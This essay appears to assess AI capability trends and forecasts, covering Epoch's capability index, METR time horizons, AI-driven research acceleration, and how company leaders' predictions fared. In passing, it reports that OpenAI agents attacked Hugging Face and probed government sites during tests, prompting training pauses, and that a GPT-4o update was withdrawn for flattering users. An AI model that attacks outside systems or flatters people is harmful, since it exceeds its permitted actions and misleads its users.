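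But the straight line depends on Epoch's choice of scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A different statistical model could stretch one part of the ECI and compress another, making steady progress appear to speed up or slow down. This is a serious problem for measuring how much smarter models have become, but less serious for forecasting benchmark scores, because the formula turns the index back into percentages.

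### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's best-known finding is that progress sped up. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90%, and reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested whether the change was real on four measures, by fitting several kinds of curve to part of the data and checking how well each predicted the rest. The ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks showed strong evidence of faster progress than a single straight line from 2023 would allow. The fourth measure did not. Two straight lines with a break between them usually fit best, so progress moved to a faster rate and then stayed there.

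The break roughly coincides with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI later calculated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first such models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without this training.

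The exact size of the change is uncertain. Epoch warns that its estimates for models from before 2023, which help determine the slower rate, are very uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which describes the research behind the index, Epoch also notes that its test for accelerations looks for a single break, while a real change may be gradual. *General capability* adds that the ECI and time horizons might have sped up together because of a shared flaw. Reinforcement learning works best on problems with checkable answers, and benchmarks consist mostly of such problems. The pace of progress could therefore have nearly doubled on tests but changed much less on other work.

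The faster rate has lasted, though. In Epoch's table, the best score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 147.5 in June 2025, or 14.6 points a year. Extending that for another year gives 162.1 for June 2026. The actual score was 162.5, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The old rate of 8 points a year would have given 155.5. But a line through two points depends heavily on which points you choose, and starting from OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 gives only 157.6. Nobody made any of these forecasts at the time, since the index didn't exist yet, and the scores are Epoch's later estimates.

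The two measures also roughly agree. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a technology writer and critic of trend forecasts, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days. That is almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023, though METR calculated it at 50% success.

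In early 2025 it was still reasonable to doubt that the faster rate would continue. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they came out too low. Other forecasters did better. In a survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, the typical forecast for scores at the end of 2025 was close on most benchmarks.

### Reasons the pace could fall

A fitted line contains no information about what causes progress, so it can't predict a change in those causes. Many technologies improve along an S-shaped curve that first rises steeply and then levels off. METR doesn't fit such a curve to time horizons because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks just like steady doubling, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off. This resemblance also means that a good fit to steady doubling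 so far is weak evidence that doubling will continue.

Reinforcement learning may have given companies a gain that they can't repeat. When they began using it heavily, it took up a small share of their computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this training can increase the amount tenfold without adding chips, but one that already uses 50% can at most double it. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted on these grounds that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Epoch's scores showed no slowdown by the summer of 2026, but the prediction extends through 2027.

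After that, growth depends on physical supply. Only a few manufacturers can make the most advanced chips, and they need years to build new factories. A data centre full of these chips needs as much electricity as a city, and new power stations and grid connections often take longer to build than the data centre. A company can pay more to get chips or power before its competitors, but they can't all do so at once.

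Cost is a related limit. Under the scaling laws described earlier, each further improvement requires multiplying spending, which soon becomes unaffordable. A company that spends $10 billion this year and triples its budget annually will need $270 billion in three years. More efficient methods have steadily reduced costs, but a forecast that relies on them depends on researchers continuing to find them.

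Companies may also slow down on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training exercises. In September OpenAI stopped training its latest models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reports that the company would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October.

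Pauses of this length hardly affect a yearly trend. If horizons double every 131 days, a two-week stop leaves a company's horizon about 7% shorter than it would have been, and a six-month stop leaves it more than 60% shorter. The trend would slow only if rivals stopped too, because it follows the best model from any company. Work inside OpenAI evidently continued. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its typical researcher used 62% more AI in October than in September, measured at list prices.

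Withholding a finished model doesn't slow research much, but it makes public scores fall behind what companies have in their laboratories. METR and Epoch mostly test models that the public can use, so if companies keep their best models private for longer, the measured trend may flatten while real progress continues. Outside forecasters won't be able to tell this from a real slowdown. They also have to specify whether a forecast covers all existing models or only those that people can buy.

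### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI companies use their own models to do research. Better models could help produce even better ones sooner, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo's group built *AI 2027* around this idea. Todd cites the group's own assessment that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, so a step that takes a year in the scenario has taken about 13 to 17 months.

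The most detailed evidence so far comes from Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and published their report on 5 November. They used Anthropic's index of benchmark results, which included unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that METR, considering everything it had seen, put the true figure for well-defined tasks between 1.3 and 3.

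METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that number very uncertain. On a simple reading, without AI, Anthropic's progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because people answered with little thought and faster work by individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

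The acceleration doesn't appear in public scores for the industry as a whole. In Epoch's table, Anthropic's best public model improved by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 points a year from then to June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. But the best score from any company rose by about 16 points a year up to August 2025 and about 15 points a year from then to June 2026. Anthropic had fallen behind OpenAI and then overtook it, a point Naam also makes. For the public models alone, catching up is enough to explain Anthropic's faster progress.

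The case for a real acceleration therefore depends heavily on unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That is hard to reconcile with METR's view of computing power, unless the extra money went mainly to other things, such as staff and data.

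Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and said the company's reason was that the information could help other developers. METR added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Anyone can check a trend line through Epoch's public scores, but readers of METR's report have to trust its judgement of data that came from Anthropic, so the third view loses some of its independence from the insiders.

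Some forecasters changed their minds anyway. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as writing that the intelligence explosion, a runaway form of recursive self-improvement, seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all". In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi argued that they should have changed their minds sooner, and asked why anyone needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their pace. He has a point. If METR is right, company leaders knew about the acceleration months before it showed up in any measurement that outsiders trusted, and forecasters who ignored their speeches missed it.

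OpenAI's figures are less dramatic and more open. *Research acceleration* reports how often its AI agents completed real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are rapid gains for seven months, about 1.0 and 1.3 in log-odds. But October's success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI concluded that people were still central to the work.

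Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from much the same data. He calculates that OpenAI's models complete 80% of real tasks only when the tasks take people about 16 minutes, and Google's only when they take about nine. Forecasts that combine the ECI with METR's horizons give lengths 33 and 41 times as long. That difference needn't matter in the long run, because horizons on real work would grow 33-fold in less than two years if they doubled every 131 days. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend forecasts implied. A few months of data from one company can't establish that, but the change in the gap is the right thing to measure.

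METR's next results also supported both sides. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reported new tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this weakness could limit how much AI speeds it up.

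Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the question of whether the process feeds on itself into three steps. More capable models provide more research labour, more labour has to produce more research, and more research has to produce better models. The second step is the doubtful one, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A company whose agents propose ten times as many experiments gains little if it has the chips to run only twice as many. Davidson thinks the doubling of pace at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this objection, since extra labour had already helped a great deal, but he still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later. METR saw nothing that would seriously obstruct progress over the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and wasn't confident.

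Epoch's index should help to show who is right. At the established rate of 14 points a year, the best score would rise from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June 2026 to about 176 in June 2027. If the whole field sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, it would reach about 189. If shortages or deliberate pauses halved the rate, it would reach about 170.

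## Did the chatbots of 2024 come to look laughably bad?

Lightcap's forecast was due on 6 May 2025 or, on the longer reading, a year later. The fairest baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, the version of GPT-4 that ChatGPT's paying subscribers had when he spoke. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a week later, was barely better at difficult work. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* gives it an ECI of 128, while GPT-4 Turbo has 127.6.

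OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o under the same name, which makes comparisons confusing. In August 2024, a new version already scored more than 30 points higher in coding than the May version on a leaderboard based on users' votes, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard*. The GPT-4o that people remember from 2025 was much better than the one OpenAI launched in May 2024.

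### Hard tasks

The best ECI score rose from 127.6 for GPT-4 Turbo to 147.1 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and to 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Epoch AI puts the plausible range at 144 to 153 for o3 and 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so the gains are far larger than the uncertainty. In the 13 months before Lightcap spoke, the best score had risen by less than two points.

That slow year makes his forecast more impressive. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in users' votes, and the programmer Simon Willison remarked that it had taken everyone else a year to catch up (Willison (2024)). At the previous year's rate, scores would have risen another two points by May 2025, but they rose nearly 20. Lightcap may have had good reason to expect a larger gain, since OpenAI must already have been working on its first reasoning models, which it released four months after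 he spoke.

These gains are easier to judge as benchmark scores. On a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo scores 10%, with the same slope as in the earlier example (*a* = 0.1), a gain of 19.5 points would raise the score to 44%, and a gain of 33.7 points would raise it to 76%.

Real benchmarks show changes of this kind. In one of them, a model gets a bug report from an open-source software project and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best model fixed 4.4% of the bugs at the end of 2023, and o3 fixed nearly 72% by early 2025, according to Utility Dive's summary of a Stanford University report. The starting figure understates a little what models could do in May 2024. By then, researchers at Princeton University had let GPT-4 search, edit and run the code by itself, and it fixed about 12% of the bugs. The bugs and their solutions are also public, so newer models may have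 been trained on some of them.

Competition mathematics is less open to that objection, because each year brings new problems. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils. In April 2025 it reported that o3 solved about 89% of the problems in the 2025 contest, which pupils had sat two months earlier.

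Humanity's Last Exam is a harder test, with about 2,500 questions that specialists wrote on subjects from classics to chemistry. GPT-4o answered about 3% correctly and o3 about 20%. GPT-5.5 Pro, using tools such as web search, scored 57.2%, according to AI Stats, a site that collects the scores companies report for their own models. The exam makes the 2024 models look worse than they were, because it contains only questions that GPT-4o and other leading models of the time had failed to answer.

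| Measure | Spring 2024 | Spring 2025 | Early to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 127.6 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 147.1 (o3) | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| METR's time horizon | about 6 minutes (GPT-4o) | about 2 hours (o3) | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 3% (GPT-4o) | about 20% (o3) | 57%, with tools (GPT-5.5 Pro) |

By May 2025 new models could do most of the competition mathematics and bug fixing that GPT-4 had nearly always failed at, but o3 still got four-fifths of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam wrong. By May 2026 the best models answered most of those questions correctly too. On this reading, the forecast came true within two years, and within one year for work with checkable answers.

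Many people didn't feel they had lived through such a leap. Marcus recalls that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had hinted that GPT-5 would be vastly better than GPT-4, and thinks the real improvements were "far more modest". But Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, on benchmarks that mattered at each time.

The timing of releases explains much of this disagreement. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.0, which is 22 points above GPT-4 Turbo but only three above o3, and subscribers had been using o3 for nearly four months when GPT-5 came out. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, and that the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, typically after about seven weeks. When companies release a slightly better model every few weeks, users rarely see a big difference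 between one model and the next, even if the total gain over two years is huge. A 2024 chatbot is most likely to look laughable to the very few people who went straight from it to the 2026 version.

### What users prefer

Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a university research project called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by its visitors' blind votes on which they prefer. By November 2026 it had counted more than nine million votes on 427 models, according to Arena (2026). It converts the votes into ratings on the chess scale described earlier. A model that trails another by 200 points should win about 24% of the time against it, or 1 / (1 + 10^(200/400)). At a gap of 400 points, the odds are ten to one in favor of the stronger model.

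Arena recalculates all its ratings together, so models from 2024 and 2026 are on the same scale. In November 2026 it rated GPT-4 Turbo at 1325 and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1346. The highest-rated model available on 6 May 2025 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 1445, tied with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A year later it was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 1503. By late November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527. The table shows how often the formula predicts that users would still choose the old model.

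| Old model | Against the best of May 2025 | Against the best of May 2026 | Against the best of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 36% | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | 33% | 26% | 24% |
| GPT-4, original version of March 2023 | 29% | 22% | 20% |

These percentages slightly overstate how often the old models win, because a tie counts as half a win, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023) by LMSYS, the group that founded the site. If one vote in five were a tie, GPT-4 Turbo's 26% against Claude Opus 4.6 would mean 16% wins, 20% ties (counted as 10%) and 64% losses.

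The weakest system Lightcap can have meant is GPT-3.5, which the free version of ChatGPT still used in early May 2024. In December 2023 LMSYS rated it 105 points below GPT-4 Turbo. If that gap has stayed about the same, GPT-3.5 is now about 283 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, and users would choose it over Claude Opus 4.6 about 16% of the time.

If "rarely" means fewer than one vote in ten, the forecast had not come true by either deadline or by November 2026. With a 12-month deadline, its slip ratio is already above 2.5. GPT-4 Turbo fell 120 points behind the leader in the first year and another 58 in the second. At the second year's pace, it would be 380 points behind, the gap that corresponds to about one vote in ten, around the end of the decade. If the threshold is instead one vote in three, the forecast was a borderline hit in May 2025 and a clear hit in May 2026.

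The gap may never reach 380 points, because a better model can't win many extra votes on prompts that both models answer well. Suppose users choose at random on 52% of prompts because they can't tell the answers apart, and prefer the new model every time on the other 48%. The old model would then win 26% of votes, which is GPT-4 Turbo's figure for May 2026. Further improvement on the other 48% wouldn't change that share. When LMSYS sorted 50,000 prompts by topic in 2023, they ranged from role-play and story writing to programming advice. One user asked for five suggestions for writing software with fewer bugs, a request GPT-4 could already answer well.

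The percentages also depend on Arena's method. In a copy of its ratings from about March 2025 on Hugging Face, xAI's Grok 3 led GPT-4 Turbo by 148 points. In November 2026 it led by 86. GPT-4 Turbo's expected share of votes against Grok 3 therefore rose from 30% to 38%, although neither model had changed. Arena now corrects for the length and formatting of answers, which attract votes regardless of content. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena also began in May 2026 to count votes from the middle of longer conversations, which tend to include harder prompts. Companies can also tune their models to win votes on Arena. These factors make the win rates uncertain by several percentage points, but not by enough to bring GPT-4 Turbo's share down to 10%.

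### The protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Thousands of users complained on Reddit and other sites, and some wrote about GPT-4o as if they had lost a friend. Their reaction suggests that many users did not find the 2024 model laughably bad. Within about a day Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within a week. Altman later wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw a model that people relied on in their work, and that some users seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology. OpenAI also made GPT-5 sound warmer.

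Some of the anger had little to do with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was several models, with a program that chose which one answered each request. That program broke down on launch day, and Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Subscribers also complained about new message limits.

But many users really did prefer GPT-4o's answers, and Arena's blind votes suggest that sentiment wasn't the only reason. The March 2025 update of GPT-4o ranks 101st on Arena's November 2026 list, ahead of GPT-5 in its strongest setting (113th) and the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI tuned for conversation (126th). The ratings differ by fewer than 20 points, so GPT-4o would win only slightly more than half of the votes against either. GPT-5 does much better on Epoch's index of difficult tests, where it scores 150.0 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.3.

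People like a chatbot partly for its manner, which can mislead them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Someone who wants encouragement may prefer a model that praises a bad business plan over one that points out the flaws. Affection for GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence that its answers were good, though it is strong evidence that its users didn't find the model laughable. A forecast about how a chatbot will look has to take that into account.

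The protest is of limited use for scoring Lightcap's forecast, because the model that people wanted back was the 2025 version of GPT-4o. The original version from May 2024 ranks 236th on Arena's list, about 100 points lower. The protest was also much weaker evidence by the second deadline. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That share understates the demand, since only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o and they had to look for it in a menu. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is also a few hundred thousand people. But most of those who could have kept using GPT-4o had switched to other models.

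### Errors and invented citations

In late May and early June 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest test of chatbots' reliability near the one-year deadline. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) describes how 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs. Journalists then checked about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sources and context, and for whether they separated opinion from fact.

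AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. At about the same time, Google's strongest model was leading Arena's ranking, which is based on users' votes. The free Gemini assistant probably ran on a smaller model, but the contrast is also a reason to be cautious about votes, because few voters check an answer's sources.

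An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, had found significant problems in 51% of answers. The EBU warns that the two studies' results aren't directly comparable, because the first covered only the BBC's own journalism, but reports that the assistants had improved. Neither study tested GPT-4 Turbo on the same questions, so they can't measure the change since May 2024. They show that the chatbots of mid-2025 made serious mistakes about the news in a fifth of their answers, which gave users little reason to find GPT-4's errors laughable by comparison.

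PersonQA, one of OpenAI's own tests, asks for facts about public figures. GPT-4o gave false answers to roughly half of the questions, and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, to 16%. Its successor o3, the most capable model on Epoch's index at the first deadline, gave false answers to 33%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. Greater ability at hard tasks didn't reliably bring greater truthfulness, so a company that had predicted steady improvement in both would have been wrong about truthfulness that spring.

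The trend improved later in the year. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported that answers with web search were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but it used prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, which most tests don't. The improvement is large, but people who don't count errors could easily miss it. If GPT-4o made a factual error in 10 out of 100 answers, GPT-5 would make one in 5 or 6 out of 100, and a careful user would still have to check everything important with either model.

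Lawyers are the most public examples of people who didn't check a chatbot's answers. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the database Marcus cited, which records such incidents.

The database grew about eightfold in less than a year, but that need not mean worse models. The number of recorded cases is roughly

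cases = filings written with AI × share with invented citations × share that someone notices and records

Suppose that the number of filings involving AI quadrupled over the year, and that judges and opposing lawyers, now alert to the problem, caught three times as large a share of the false citations. These changes alone would make the count 12 times as large, so the actual increase of about eight times would mean that the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations had fallen by a third. If AI use had only doubled and detection hadn't changed, the same increase would mean that the share had quadrupled. Nobody has measured how many filings involve AI, so the database can't show which case is closer to the truth. It is an especially poor guide to the newest models, because many lawyers use free or old ones and courts often take months to deal with a filing.

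The growing count suggests that many users did not consider chatbots too unreliable to use. Hundreds of lawyers trusted a chatbot's citations even after years of news reports about colleagues who had been punished for doing so.

If the forecast is read as a claim about reliability, it was wrong in May 2025. An updated GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's standard model then, and a few months later subscribers demanded to keep it. There is less evidence for May 2026. Nearly all users had moved to newer models, but most moved because OpenAI changed the default, and people can switch to a better product without having found the old one unusable. Without evidence that people who relied on GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 now find its error rate unacceptable, the forecast also counts as wrong at the second deadline, though less certainly.

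### Embarrassing in hindsight

The best evidence that the 2024 systems have become embarrassing comes from much smaller and cheaper models. In May 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was among the best models in the world and needed a data centre to run. In March 2025, two months before the first deadline, Google released Gemma 3, a family of models that anyone can download for free. The 12-billion-parameter version runs on a good home computer and ranks 20 places above GPT-4 Turbo on Arena's list.

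Prices have fallen just as far. Arena lists GPT-4 Turbo at $10 per million tokens that a user sends and $30 per million that the model writes. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family of August 2025, ranks slightly higher with users and costs $0.03 and $0.20. It writes more tokens because it reasons before it answers, so the saving on each answer is smaller than these prices suggest, but GPT-4 Turbo still costs many times more per answer.

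Some of GPT-4o's failures also look silly now, but at least one of them already looked silly before later models improved on it. In the summer of 2024, when GPT-4o was the newest model available, people amused themselves by asking chatbots how many times the letter *r* appears in "strawberry", and GPT-4o often answered two. Models split text into tokens that usually contain several letters, so they don't process a word letter by letter unless they spell it out first. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps like this, usually got it right from September 2024.

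However, a model that wins a quarter of blind votes against the best chatbot in the world doesn't usually give laughably bad answers in ordinary conversation. Its mistakes are concentrated in long or difficult tasks, which many users never set it. Whether the 2024 systems now look laughable therefore depends largely on what someone uses them for. Someone who wants a birthday message might not notice the difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Opus 4.6. A programmer who hands whole projects to Opus 4.6 would find GPT-4 Turbo almost useless for the same job, since METR estimates that the 2024 models were limited to tasks of a few minutes.

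For programmers and other demanding users, the forecast had probably come true by May 2026, and arguably a year earlier. For most other people, it had not come true by May 2025, when the ChatGPT they used every day was an updated GPT-4o. Nobody has run the blind test with old answers that could settle whether it had come true for them by May 2026.

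## How company leaders' dated predictions turned out

Lightcap's remark was a single forecast with an unclear deadline and no agreed test. To estimate how often company forecasts come true, we need more of them, each precise enough to grade.

### Rules for grading

Grading starts with the speaker's exact words, including the hedges. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI "may" be writing practically all code a year later. Many people later treated this as a firm prediction. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is one of Amodei's sharper critics, but even he objects to that misreading in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

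No outcome can refute a statement that something "may" happen, so the grades below record only whether the event happened in time. Saying that something will "probably" happen is a stronger claim. If someone says "probably" about ten events and means a 70% chance each time, about three should fail to happen. One failure is little evidence of poor judgement, but eight failures out of ten would show serious overconfidence.

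The next two rules favour the speaker. If a forecast gives a range of dates, the later one is the deadline, and "next year" runs to 31 December. A forecast also counts only once its deadline has passed. Forecasts for 2026 can't fail until the year ends, so counting those that have already come true by late November 2026 would make the record look better than it is.

This section leaves out predictions about release dates, because companies choose those dates. Altman said in June 2025 that GPT-5 would probably arrive that summer, and it did, but this shows only that OpenAI kept to its schedule.

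### Eleven predictions that have come due

Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, collects AI predictions every year and grades the old ones. Her collection is the source for the wording of what Musk and Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted, and of the second prediction by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg made his first prediction on Joe Rogan's podcast. Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, posted his on Twitter. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made hers while speaking at Dartmouth College, and Altman's comes from his blog post *Reflections*.

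| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, June 2023 | Hallucinations "largely eliminated by 2025" | End of 2025 | Chatbots still made many false statements | Miss |
| Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years, an hour's talk with a model could be like talking to "a generally well educated human" | August 2026 | Arguably true of the best chatbots | Probable hit |
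| Musk, March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | AI beat most people at some tasks and did badly at others | Miss |
| Murati, June 2024 | "PhD intelligence for specific tasks" in about a year and a half | December 2025 | OpenAI's o1 beat PhD holders on a science test in September 2024 | Hit |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Programmers used agents heavily, but most companies saw no financial benefit from AI | Miss |
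| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | "Probably in 2025", an AI that works as a sort of mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | The best models could do about five hours' work at even odds | Miss |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | About half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Miss |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In 12 months AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Over 80% at Anthropic two months after the deadline | Miss |
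| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI writes most of the code for Meta's AI work in 12 to 18 months | October 2026 | Probably true, judging by other AI companies | Probable hit |
| Schrittwieser, September 2025 | Models work alone for "full days (8 working hours)" by mid-2026 | Mid-2026 | METR measured a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 | Hit |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated "research intern" by September 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI declared the goal met on 6 September | Hit, by its own judgement |

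Five of the eleven predictions are hits of some kind (45%), but only Murati's and Schrittwieser's are reasonably clear hits (18%). Excluding the two "may" statements, which nothing could have refuted, five of nine came true (56%). The base rate therefore depends heavily on the grader's choices. These are also well-known predictions, and nobody knows how typical they are of everything company leaders say.

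Murati's prediction came true early. When the interviewer pressed her for a date, she said about a year and a half. Three months later, OpenAI reported that o1 had answered 78% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with about 70% for experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited. The slip ratio is about 0.2. Murati almost certainly knew about o1 when she spoke, so this is a good example of an insider predicting something that was already partly developed. She had also claimed very little, since "specific tasks" left her free to choose the tasks.

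Schrittwieser's prediction was bolder, and it also came true early by METR's 50% time horizon. The result is different at the stricter 80% success rate, where Todd puts the horizon at only about three hours in April 2026. An employer who assigns a full day's work usually expects better than even odds that it will be finished. OpenAI's agents, working alone on the company's own research, still failed at about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Schrittwieser also got his date by extending METR's trend, so his success is evidence for trend forecasting as much as for inside knowledge.

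OpenAI's research intern was a target from the beginning, and Altman said when he announced it that the company might totally fail to reach it. *Research acceleration* describes the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI set the goal, chose this definition and measured the result itself, so meeting the goal is much less informative than it would be if METR had measured it.

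The two probable hits need even more caution. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. If he is right, Zuckerberg's second prediction has very likely come true, but a rival's general remark is poor evidence about Meta. Whether Amodei's 2023 prediction came true depends on what we expect from a well-educated person. A current chatbot knows more than any such person and can stay fluent for an hour, but it may invent a citation, which a careful graduate would not do. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one commenter found Amodei's predictions from that period reasonable and consistent with each other, while another thought he had probably been too optimistic over the years.

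Among the misses, Musk's is the hardest to test. Taylor called it "mostly false" but added that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to judge. A model may beat every human competitor in a mathematics contest yet be unable to run a small shop for a month. If "smarter than any single human" means better at everything a clever person does, AI clearly fell short at the end of 2025. Musk has since made a stronger claim. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure", which means by 31 December 2026. Because he said "for sure", a miss would count against him more than the earlier one did.

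Zuckerberg's first prediction can be read two ways because he said "sort of." If he meant an AI that a company could trust with a project lasting weeks, as it would a mid-level engineer, he was wrong by a wide margin. If he meant only that an AI could write code as well as such an engineer on short, clear tasks, a generous grader could count the prediction as correct.

### Ninety per cent of code

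Amodei's prediction about code has received more attention than any other in the table. It includes a percentage and a short deadline, and he later said publicly that it had come true.

He made it on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York. He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in a year. He said a programmer would still have to specify what the program was for and make the main design decisions. He did not claim that companies would need 90% fewer programmers.

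He didn't say whose code he meant. The Information, a technology news outlet, took it to be "all code", which is the natural reading. On that reading the prediction failed badly, since most programmers don't work at AI companies and many adopted the tools slowly. A more lenient reading, which Greenblatt uses, covers only the code at Anthropic, where employees had the newest models and strong reasons to use them. One LessWrong commenter doubted that this reading is more lenient, because companies that produce routine software might get a larger share of their code from AI than a company that is inventing something new.

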